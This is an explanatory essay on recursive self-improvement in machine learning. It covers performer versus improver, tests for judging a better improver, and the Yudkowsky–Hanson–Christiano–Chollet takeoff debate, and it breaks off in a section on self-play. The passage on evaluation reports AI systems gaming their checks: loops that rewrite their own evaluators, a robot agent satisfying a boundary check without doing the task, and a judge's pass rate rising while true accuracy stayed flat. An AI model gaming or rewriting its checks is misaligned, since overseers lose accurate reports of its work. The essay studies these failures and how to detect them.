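# Improving performance versus improving the improver in machine learning

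## What separates a better performer from a better improver

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, in response to data or experience. The procedure that adjusts them usually stays the same throughout. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess using one learning algorithm that people had written beforehand. Some researchers work on the procedure itself. They look for learning rules that need less data, network designs that train faster, and lately AI agents that can do this searching on their own.

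Improving performance and improving the improver can both raise a test score. The distinction matters because a system that improves the source of its own improvements might improve faster and faster. I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines designing better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" rests on that possibility.

### Performer, learner, improver

Task performance is how well a system does on the tasks its developers test it on, such as winning chess games or fixing software bugs. The learner is the procedure that turns data or experience into better task performance. It includes the update rule, the network's architecture, and the training recipe. The improver is whatever changes the learner or the agent that engineers have built around a model. It can be a search algorithm, another AI system, a team of people, or the system itself.

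In symbols, let θ (theta) stand for the parameters and φ (phi) for the learner. In round t the learner takes the current parameters and some data D and returns new parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = φₜ(θₜ, Dₜ)

Repeating this step is the inner loop. If something also revises the learner, there is an outer loop, in which an improver I takes the current learner and a record H of how earlier learners did, and returns a new learner:

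φₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(φₜ, Hₜ)

That leaves three cases.

- With a fixed learner, φ stays constant and only θ changes. This is AlphaZero's case.
- With a fixed improver, φ changes and I does not. Engineers write a search program, it finds a better learning rule, and at the end the search program is still the one they wrote.
- With a self-applied improver, what I finds goes back into I, so the next search begins with a different searcher.

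Most meta-learning (training a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly) and most architecture search (automated search through possible network designs) use a fixed improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, covers the best-known examples. MAML learns starting parameters from which a fixed adaptation rule works well. RL² trains a recurrent network until its weights encode a fast learning algorithm. In both, the outer loop, which is the improver, stays exactly as its programmers wrote it. A method with "meta" in its name has an outer loop, but that loop does not necessarily change.

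A change to the same kind of file can improve either the performer or the improver. Han and colleagues classify a component by its use. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, is part of the performer when a robot uses it to plan movements, and part of the learning process when the robot uses it to generate practice data.

### What the next halving costs

Suppose a learner needs 1,000,000 examples to reach some target accuracy. Engineers search for a better learning rule, using 100 GPU-days of compute (for example, 100 graphics processors running for a day), and find one that needs only 500,000. Every training run that uses this rule then needs half as much data. How many GPU-days would it take to find a rule that needs only 250,000?

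If the searcher is unchanged and good rules are no harder to find than before, the next halving will take another 100 GPU-days. It could easily take more, since the searcher now has a better rule to beat. If each halving is twice as hard to find as the last, the next two will take 200 and 400 GPU-days.

Suppose the searcher is itself a neural network that learns from the rules it has already tried which one to try next, and the engineers retrain it with the new rule. If it then needs half as many trials, and trials account for all the compute, the next halving takes 50 GPU-days instead of 100, and the one after that takes 25. The infinite series of halvings, including the first, would take 200 GPU-days in total. These assumptions are generous. Half of the original compute may have gone to checking candidates, which no learning rule speeds up. In that case, the compute per halving would fall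 to 75 GPU-days, then 62.5, and never below 50.

| Cost in GPU-days | To 500,000 | To 250,000 | To 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher unchanged, halvings equally hard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Searcher unchanged, each halving twice as hard | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Each rule improves the searcher, halvings equally hard | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Each rule improves the searcher, each halving twice as hard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
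| Each rule improves the searcher, half the first bill is irreducible | 100 | 75 | 62.5 |

Two rows of the table are identical, even though one describes a searcher that gets better as the problem gets harder and the other describes a searcher that stays the same on a problem of constant difficulty. Resource use alone therefore cannot distinguish them. Whether a self-applied improver accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find compared with how much each one helps the next search.

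### Engelbart and Yampolskiy

The distinction predates these systems. Computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart wanted to know where an organization should spend money to become much more capable. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), he built on a framework he dated to 1962 and separated three activities. A is the organization's ordinary work, B is improving A, and C is improving B, for instance by bringing new skills into the improvement team or running its pilot projects better. Money spent on A gives a one-off boost. Money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. Engelbart described these effects of B and C as raising the first and second derivatives of the improvement curve.

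In machine learning, B corresponds to the learner and C to the improver. Engelbart also drew feedback paths to show improvement activities using their own products, which he called bootstrapping. He looked for skills that served both ordinary work and improvement work, because improving those skills would help both. Programming is such a skill for an AI agent, because customers pay for it and building a better agent requires it. The scheme does not specify how large any of these boosts will be.

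Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted software into three levels. Self-modification rewrites code without making it better, as when a computer virus changes its appearance to escape detection. Self-improvement, the "weak" level, tunes a system while its basic algorithm stays much the same, and the returns soon diminish. Recursive self-improvement, the "strong" level, requires a system that "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy discussed metalearning under the weak level because one component optimizes another. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also place architecture search at the weak level, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

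On this account, a system that buys extra memory runs better but is no better at improving itself, so adding hardware does not count as recursion. To count, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The program is applied to itself, but Yampolskiy classes this as weak self-improvement because, in his theory, a truly recursive system escapes diminishing returns. His definition of recursive self-improvement therefore includes a prediction about future gains. It seems better to ask separately whether an improver's results go back into it, and whether the gains then grow, hold steady or fade.

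### The matched-improver test

Researchers can test whether a new improver is better than an old one by giving each a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, then measuring the systems they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) defines J(P) as the performance that procedure P produces from a common starting learner with given resources, and a new procedure P′ as an improvement when J(P′) > J(P).

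A test of MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improvement procedure, compared its original improver with its updated one. Each worked on a copy of the same released system, with equal budgets and sealed test data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

An ordinary run tests its early improver only on the early system and its late improver only on the late system, so a difference in gains could come from the improver or from the system. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that passes through two states, A and B, both scoring zero on the test. Suppose that any improver gains 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. Someone who compares the old improver at A with the new one at B sees gains that differ by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. It is just as easy to miss that an improver has got better, because its gains can shrink near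 the top of a test, where there is little left to gain. Chen and colleagues prove that if each state of the system always comes with the same improver, no number of such runs will separate the two explanations. Separating them requires observing some improver on a system state it was not paired with in those runs.

For the same reason, the starting systems have to be identical. Equal starting scores are not enough, because A and B also had equal scores.

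The test needs three controls, one of which is equal compute. A new improver that calls its language model ten times as often may do better only because it searches more. Matching the number of proposals is not enough, because two improvers can make the same number while using very different amounts of computation. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' review that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 33 compared the system with a baseline on a matched budget.

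Another control is to test on unseen tasks, which played no part in choosing which changes to keep. Chen and colleagues work out what happens without them when a loop tries 99 changes that have no effect and accepts any whose noisy score beats the best so far. The second score drawn has a 1/2 chance of being a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on, so the loop accepts about four useless changes on average. With bell-shaped noise, the reported gain averages about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise, while the true gain is zero. The developers of one system, Athanor, saw this effect in practice when they re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, 19 of which had done better in the first evaluation than they did on average afterwards.

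The remaining control is a fixed evaluator, the test or judge that decides what counts as better. If the loop rewrites its own evaluator, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable and can rise because the grading got easier. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. A fixed evaluator can still be flawed. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues discuss, the success check used a spherical boundary around the target. The agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface and never completed the task over 123 rounds of accepted changes. Similarly, in a self-play experiment with a language model as judge, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy against hidden answers stayed at 0.20. The evaluator in a matched-improver test should therefore be fixed and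 should not miss the same errors as the judge that guided the search.

Of the 26 studies in the review that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 start an earlier and a later improver from identical systems with matched budgets. A common substitute is to run the loop twice, once with the improver free to change and once with it frozen, as in the self-rewriting agents called Hyperagents. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a run, but not whether the late improver beats the early one, because the two runs reach different states. The review covers only preprints that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their title or abstract, and the lack of a test doesn't show that an improver failed to get better. Even a properly run test can find no clear difference. The developers of AIDE², an agent that does machine-learning research, started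 an agent that their system had discovered and a human-engineered agent from the same point, with three runs each. The runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers reported the result as inconclusive.

Passing the test shows that an improver is better, but not where the improvement came from, since a human engineer could have written the better version. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore adds a harder comparison. Researchers let the updated improver revise itself twice from the same starting point, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The improver has improved itself only if the gained knowledge leads to a better revision and the resulting improver also beats the one that produced it.

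### What "recursive self-improvement" means in 2026

Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, observes in a July 2026 note that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models get better. Some people count any such feedback, while others require it to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic instead require a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and described a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity rises at a compounding rate.

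Autonomy concerns who does the improving, which is a separate question from whether the improver gets better at it. If a machine designs its successor with no human help, but the successor is no better at designing, the machine has replaced the engineers without speeding up improvement.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) sets an efficiency condition: each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue over successive generations. He also points out that progress can accelerate without meeting this condition if people and machines join the effort quickly enough to more than offset its rising difficulty.

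*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies systems by whether their evaluator is fixed. It uses "bounded self-refinement" for systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed anchor. Nearly all the surveyed papers are about the bounded kind. A matched-improver test needs a fixed evaluator, so the further a system moves towards the open-ended category, the harder it becomes to show that it is improving.

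Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own prompts and tools, keeps whatever raises its score on a fixed set of tests, and works under engineers who approve each release. This is recursive self-improvement in the loosest usage of the term, but not in Favaro and Clark's. Chen, Wang and Qu would call it bounded because the tests are fixed. Sunehag would ask whether the tenth version needs fewer resources than the first to find improvements. The answer in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) depends on what the agent rewrites, because the function that revises the learner must itself be revised and then guide later revisions.

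Han and colleagues grade the evidence from L0 to L3, which is more useful than another yes-or-no definition. For example, a robot learning to grasp is at L0 if it corrects its grip during one attempt but loses the correction at the next reset. At L1, it keeps what it learned and does better in later attempts. At L2, the system changes part of how it learns, such as which failures it practises on, and uses the changed process to train its next policy. L3 is equivalent to the matched-improver test. It requires proof that the change produces larger gains from the same starting learner, with the same resources and independent tests.

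Han and colleagues use "improver" to mean φ, the process that updates the robot's skills, and they count a revision of φ even when the program that writes the revisions never changes. A fixed code generator that keeps producing better reward functions could therefore earn an L3 grade, but it would not count as recursive self-improvement under the definition in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*.

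METR's researchers abandoned the phrase as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. An improver can pass every test described above without producing feedback that strong.

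## Three views of what self-improvement implies for the pace of AI

People predicted feedback that strong as early as 1965, before anyone could measure it. This section compares three views of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that a system able to rewrite its own thinking would break with all earlier patterns of growth. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect progress to become very fast but to pass through intermediate stages. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues that feedback of this kind is common and that other constraints limit it.

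### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he did not try to guess what principles they would use.

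The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the premise that would rule this out the "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

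### An optimizer that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky looked for support for such a premise in the history of life and technology. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the essays in which he and Hanson argued about it, most written for a shared blog in 2008.

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls an optimization process, anything that can find rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and human engineering are both examples. In both, the designs improve while the process that finds them stays nearly constant. Cats evolved without changing how selection works, and people went from farming to physics with brains of the same basic design. There are a few exceptions, and Yudkowsky thinks everything moved faster after each one. The evolution of sex, for example, changed selection itself by letting it recombine genes.

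He describes human achievement as a stack of levels. Natural selection built the brain's circuitry. People used that circuitry to develop methods of thinking, such as science, and used those methods to produce knowledge, which they apply to problems such as building a bridge. Solving problems adds to knowledge and sometimes improves the methods, but it has never improved the circuitry.

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, as they might ask for any other program. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory. The lowest level of the stack has then changed the highest, which makes the AI a self-applied improver.

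Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid $100 after ten years if its owner spends the interest. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment gets compound growth. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations. The example shows why a trend from before reinvestment begins is a poor guide to what happens afterward.

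In Yudkowsky's argument, brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace under constant selection, and technology grew exponentially or a little faster with constant brains. If the technology now improves the brain, he argued, progress "should either flatline or FOOM". FOOM was his word for a single system's jump far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Weak systems flatline because they run out of improvements they can find, so human programmers have to improve the AI until it can continue without them. He thought growth at a pace people could follow was very unlikely, because it would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

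This step is the easiest to dispute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual equation for such a loop, in which a system's capability A determines how fast A itself grows:

dA/dt = cAʳ

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. If r is between 0 and 1, capability grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. With r = 1/2, it grows roughly with the square of time. The system's output feeds back into its growth in all three cases, so feedback alone does not imply that growth must either level off or explode. Yudkowsky needs separate evidence that returns are high.

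### What reinvestment has to return

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it applies its improvements to itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produced through fission.

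Suppose each unit of improvement in an AI makes k further units possible. If k is 0.9, one unit leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and the total never exceeds 10. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than 100 units. Yudkowsky made a case for each of three possibilities.

The case for k below 1 is that most search problems get exponentially harder. If investing w units of thought returns only log(w) units of improvement, then 1,000 units return about 6.9. Adding those 6.9 to the original 1,000 and investing again returns 6.91, so reinvesting the improvement barely raises the return.

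The case for k slightly above 1 comes from the world economy. People have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and output has grown roughly exponentially, without collapsing or exploding. On this view, which Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, there is no reason to expect this pattern of growth to change when AIs do some of the thinking.

Yudkowsky himself argued from human evolution that k is well above 1. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. So natural selection, which has no foresight, seems not to have met steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. People have invented everything since then without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could.

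This evidence extends only to the human level, and the dispute is about what happens above it. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, so there must be room for improvement. He estimated that people devote so little of their thought to the key insights in science that correcting this alone would speed up the thinking part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson disagreed, replying that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

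Growth can be slow even when k is above 1, because its speed also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the promptly released neutrons alone had produced the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about AI. It shows that the curve can become vertical only if the "generation time", the time taken to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. For example, suppose each generation of AI doubles capability and takes half as long to build as the last, starting from one year. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than a month, growth is faster than exponential only until the fifth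 generation. After that, capability doubles once a month, which is extraordinarily fast but still exponential. The essay also finds growth patterns that are faster than exponential but never become vertical, such as dA/dt = A log(A).

So a FOOM needs returns that stay high over many short rounds. A week did not seem short to Yudkowsky, because an ordinary processor can perform about 10¹⁵ consecutive steps in that time, but he added that a two-year takeoff would still be fast enough for his argument.

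### Automating research and rewriting oneself

In 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking of a program that edits its own source code. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. A wiki entry, *recursive self improvement*, puts neural networks among the architectures that would have a harder time improving themselves, because nobody designed them for it.

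AI systems that work on AI today write code, filter data and run experiments, much as human researchers do, and the results go into a new model. OpenAI also applies the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to systems that help train their successors, as Willison (2026) noted on his weblog.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries object to this wider use. They point out that his case for a sudden jump assumed a system that understands its own workings and can change them directly. An AI that does research may notice that the current model has poor working memory but know no better than a human colleague how to fix it. It has to try a change, wait for the training run and test the result. These critics still expect automated research to speed up AI a great deal. Some of them also worry that advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could one day give AI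 systems the direct access to their own workings that they now lack.

Despite this objection, there is still a loop if each model is better at research than the one before and does the research for the next. Models are then improving the improver, even though none edits its own parameters. But each round takes longer and gives people a chance to look at what has changed.

Recent models of the loop also tend to leave out increases in the intelligence of the AI researchers, which Yudkowsky cared about most. Many of them measure how much research labour a company can get from its chips, since more efficient software lets it run more AI researchers at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this describes an explosion of labour, in which the researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. In 2008, Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Hanson's models, which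 contained more and cheaper minds that were all about as clever as people.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements private and continue refining the tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor, then compared UberTool with a real case.

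Engelbart, the pioneer of bootstrapping, understood in 1962 what computers could do for it. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight. Most tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

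Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because it improved people's tools but not their brains. That difference is real, but his argument assumes that redesigning a mind takes only a few deep insights, which Hanson doubted. Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because a great many details are right, so nobody expects a theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest.

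Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account of history. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. Hanson counted three big jumps in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky's examples of human inventions that changed the improver were writing and science. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

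Yudkowsky answered that population and output are the wrong things to measure. If a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy, there could be fewer wolves than before, even though selection has produced a better one. The point is sound, but it makes his theory much harder to check against the historical record. Hanson asked how anyone could be confident in ideas that do not connect to historical data.

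They also disagreed widely about how much growth a takeover would require. Hanson imagined a system finding twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its effectiveness and helped it find the next. Together they would multiply its ability by about a million, but he thought a takeover would require growth of over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought people might spend some years bringing an AI to the critical point. It would then need to grow by another two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology, which would lead to further growth. Hanson gave a probability below 1%, and Yudkowsky one above 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning.

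Hanson's main disagreement was over whether one project could leave the others behind. He expected AI developers to share standards and to improve their systems mostly by adding "content", his term for everything a system has learned or been given, as opposed to its basic architecture. The whole sector might then grow very quickly without any one firm getting far ahead. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade content in this way, because two AIs of different design that had each learned what an apple is would store the idea in forms the other could not use.

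Neither side's view fully fits what happened next. Most large language models have used variants of one architecture, the transformer, and have learned from much of the same public text. That is close to Hanson's picture of shared designs and a vast inheritance of human knowledge. But Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and he had more hope for Cyc, a project that entered common-sense facts by hand. Cyc's approach has not kept up with language models trained on text.

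*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement puts one project far ahead only if it is the fastest route to progress. If projects progress faster by copying competitors, they stay close together.

Hanson still expects rapid change. He has predicted that the world economy will eventually double in size every month to year. He expects the gains to be widely spread and the jump in growth to resemble earlier ones.

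### Christiano and the mediocre self-improver

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" reaches a similar conclusion without relying on economic history. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of almost any technology is easier to make than the good version and nearly as useful, so somebody usually makes the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will therefore come before one that is great at it.

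Suppose one generation of AI makes research 10% faster, the next 50% faster and a later one three times as fast. By the time a system arrives that could speed up research a hundredfold, the field is already moving quickly and most of the easy improvements are gone. Yudkowsky's account includes the same feedback loop, but here it has already been running for years. Christiano proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He called this slow takeoff, although growth at that rate would be unprecedented.

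He named nuclear weapons as probably the best counterexample to his rule. Atomic nuclei store vastly more energy than chemical explosives, and a chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material, so nobody could have built a slightly worse atomic bomb first. He saw no comparable reason to expect a gap in AI.

Yudkowsky does see a threshold, and he illustrates it with Fermi's reactor. Fermi's team raised the neutron multiplication factor, k, in small steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step, until one more small step made it keep climbing. An AI's skill at research could improve just as smoothly, with early systems finding a few improvements and then stalling until one system crosses the threshold. Yudkowsky suspected that something like this happened between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains have similar gross anatomy. In 2021 he still thought it very likely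 that an AI somewhat above human level would go on to reach strong superintelligence unless people prevented it.

Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology or building up a culture. Once evolution began to favor those abilities, they improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful for research, so there should not be much neglected ability left to emerge. His argument also addresses the reactor example. Only neutrons produce neutrons in a reactor, whereas human researchers and extra computing power also drive progress in AI, so a self-improver with k below 1 still adds to a process that is already growing. Progress therefore has no sharp break as k passes 1, unless k rises very fast or the rounds are very short.

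Recent forecasts tend to describe a rapid speed-up that takes years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI research that could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away, and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030 or sooner. That forecast allows up to about three years between the two milestones, whereas Yudkowsky spoke of weeks in 2008.

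### Chollet and the loop that weakens

Chollet's 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" disputes Good's premises. He argues that intelligence is always fitted to a body and an environment, rather than being a quantity that a mind has on its own and could increase. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggests, might not even keep the octopus alive.

He also argues that individual minds do not design minds. Billions of human brains have existed, and none, working alone, has produced an intelligence greater than itself. What people can do depends mostly on language, books, tools and institutions, and a machine somewhat cleverer than a person would depend on them too. Civilization as a whole might develop better AI, but it has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

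His evidence for that last claim is science, which he treats as a self-improving system. Scientific results lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more results. The number of researchers has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years, yet Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Early researchers make the easy discoveries, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and each newcomer has more to learn before contributing. He concludes that as one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

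Yudkowsky published a reply within weeks. He wrote that even if human intelligence is well fitted to its surroundings, people can do far more than chimpanzees in a huge variety of environments, including many their ancestors never encountered. He argued that the world has regularities, and that a mind better at finding them will do better almost everywhere.

Chollet's evidence from science is harder to answer, but it has two weaknesses. First, there is no agreed unit of progress in physics, so "about as much" is a judgement about how important the discoveries were. Second, the number of scientists grew, but the ability of each one did not. Yudkowsky had remarked in the 2008 debate that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years. The history of science shows how quickly returns fall when an improver of roughly constant intelligence gets more staff and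 better equipment. It is much weaker evidence about an improver that itself becomes more intelligent. Still, it gives good reason to think that discoveries get harder to make, and economists have since tried to estimate how fast.

More recent sceptics accept that AI is speeding up its own development and look at what would limit that acceleration. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* first argues that training the best models takes enormous amounts of capital and computing power, which customers eventually have to pay for. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explaining that he could not commit to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold.

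The essay next argues that when AI has taken over 95% of a process, the remaining 5% sets the pace. That part may be human judgement, scientific taste or bureaucracy. If it takes 5% of the original time, the process can run at most twenty times as fast, even if the automated steps take no time. At that rate a year's progress would take less than three weeks, so this argument rules out an unlimited explosion but not a very sudden change. The limit depends on how much of the work stays slow, and for how long.

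In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's general answer to bottlenecks is that a capable agent would look for ways around them. A neutron-absorbing rod slows a pile of uranium because the uranium does not try to push it out, but an AI short of computing power could earn money to buy more or find an algorithm that needs less. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* agrees that this can happen but argues that it takes time. For example, Indian drug makers in the 1990s got around the costs of Western research and development by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, but they needed years of trials and dealings with regulators before the industry changed.

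Much of that delay concerns the use of AI in the wider economy rather than how fast the models improve, a distinction the essay also draws. The essay predicts that each gain in capability will take less time than the last and that economic growth will eventually be very high, but that the wider economy is unlikely to grow faster than exponentially this decade. Someone could agree with all this and still expect an AI company's internal models to pull far ahead of what the public uses.

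The essay also suggests that current systems are probably better at exploiting an existing approach than at inventing a new one. Salvaggio takes this point further, noting that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, while research also involves problems that cannot be checked this way. In a 2026 study he describes, AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers by human scientists, who then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering but failed at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio adds that agents working together are often copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas.

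These weaknesses belong to particular systems, so a better model could remove them. They may also matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because a computer can check how fast a program runs or how well a trained network predicts unseen text, and AI companies care a great deal about both. People can also choose the questions and leave the rest to agents, as they do in most of this work now. But if agents cannot learn to choose good questions, each round of improvement will still need human judgement, which limits how short the round can be.

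### The questions that divide them

Some of these disagreements concern systems that do not exist yet. Others depend on things that people can already measure, at least in part.

- How far can a fixed learner go? If one unchanging learning procedure can take a system well past human ability in many fields, AI could advance suddenly without any improvement to the improver. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2017 over whether DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was evidence of this.
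- What has automated search for better learners returned? Yudkowsky's view needs many large improvements in design that a machine could find quickly. Hanson asked in 2008 what evidence there was for "a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights", and automated searches have since produced some.
- Are better agents also better improvers? Good assumed that skill at intellectual work in general includes skill at designing machines. If an agent can get much better at its tasks while its successors gain no more from its help, the loop is weak. Christiano would expect the two abilities to rise together and gradually, and Yudkowsky would look for a threshold.
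- How much does AI already speed up its own development? A large and steadily growing effect would fit Christiano's account, and it would count against Chollet's if it continued without matching growth in staff and computing power. METR attempted an estimate for Anthropic in November 2026.
- Do the gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding more? Chollet's reading of the history of science suggests that they do not, and Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution suggests that they can. The answer may also change along the way, since a loop can accelerate for several rounds and then slow down when it runs short of computing power, data or good ideas.

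## Self-play with a fixed learning algorithm

Most research on how far a fixed learning algorithm can go has used self-play in board games. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and adjusts itself according to the results. Its opponent gets stronger as it does, and it needs neither a human opponent nor records of expert games.

### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, described an early example in 1959. His checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played against another, Beta. Once Alpha had won often enough, Beta took over its scoring formula. Samuel reported that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

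Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights, but Samuel made the changes to its learning algorithm himself. In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights swung erratically. Samuel found several causes, including that the program learned incorrectly when its opponent played badly and that it replaced features too often. After he corrected these faults, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the first 28 games in a new series. He also had to supply the list of 38 features from which the program selected 16 at a time, because he had found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reports that his redesigned learner of 1967 played much better but still could not outplay checkers masters.

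Backgammon gave self-play its first success near champion level. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a neural network to estimate the outcome of a game from any position. After each move, a fixed rule adjusted the network's weights w:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

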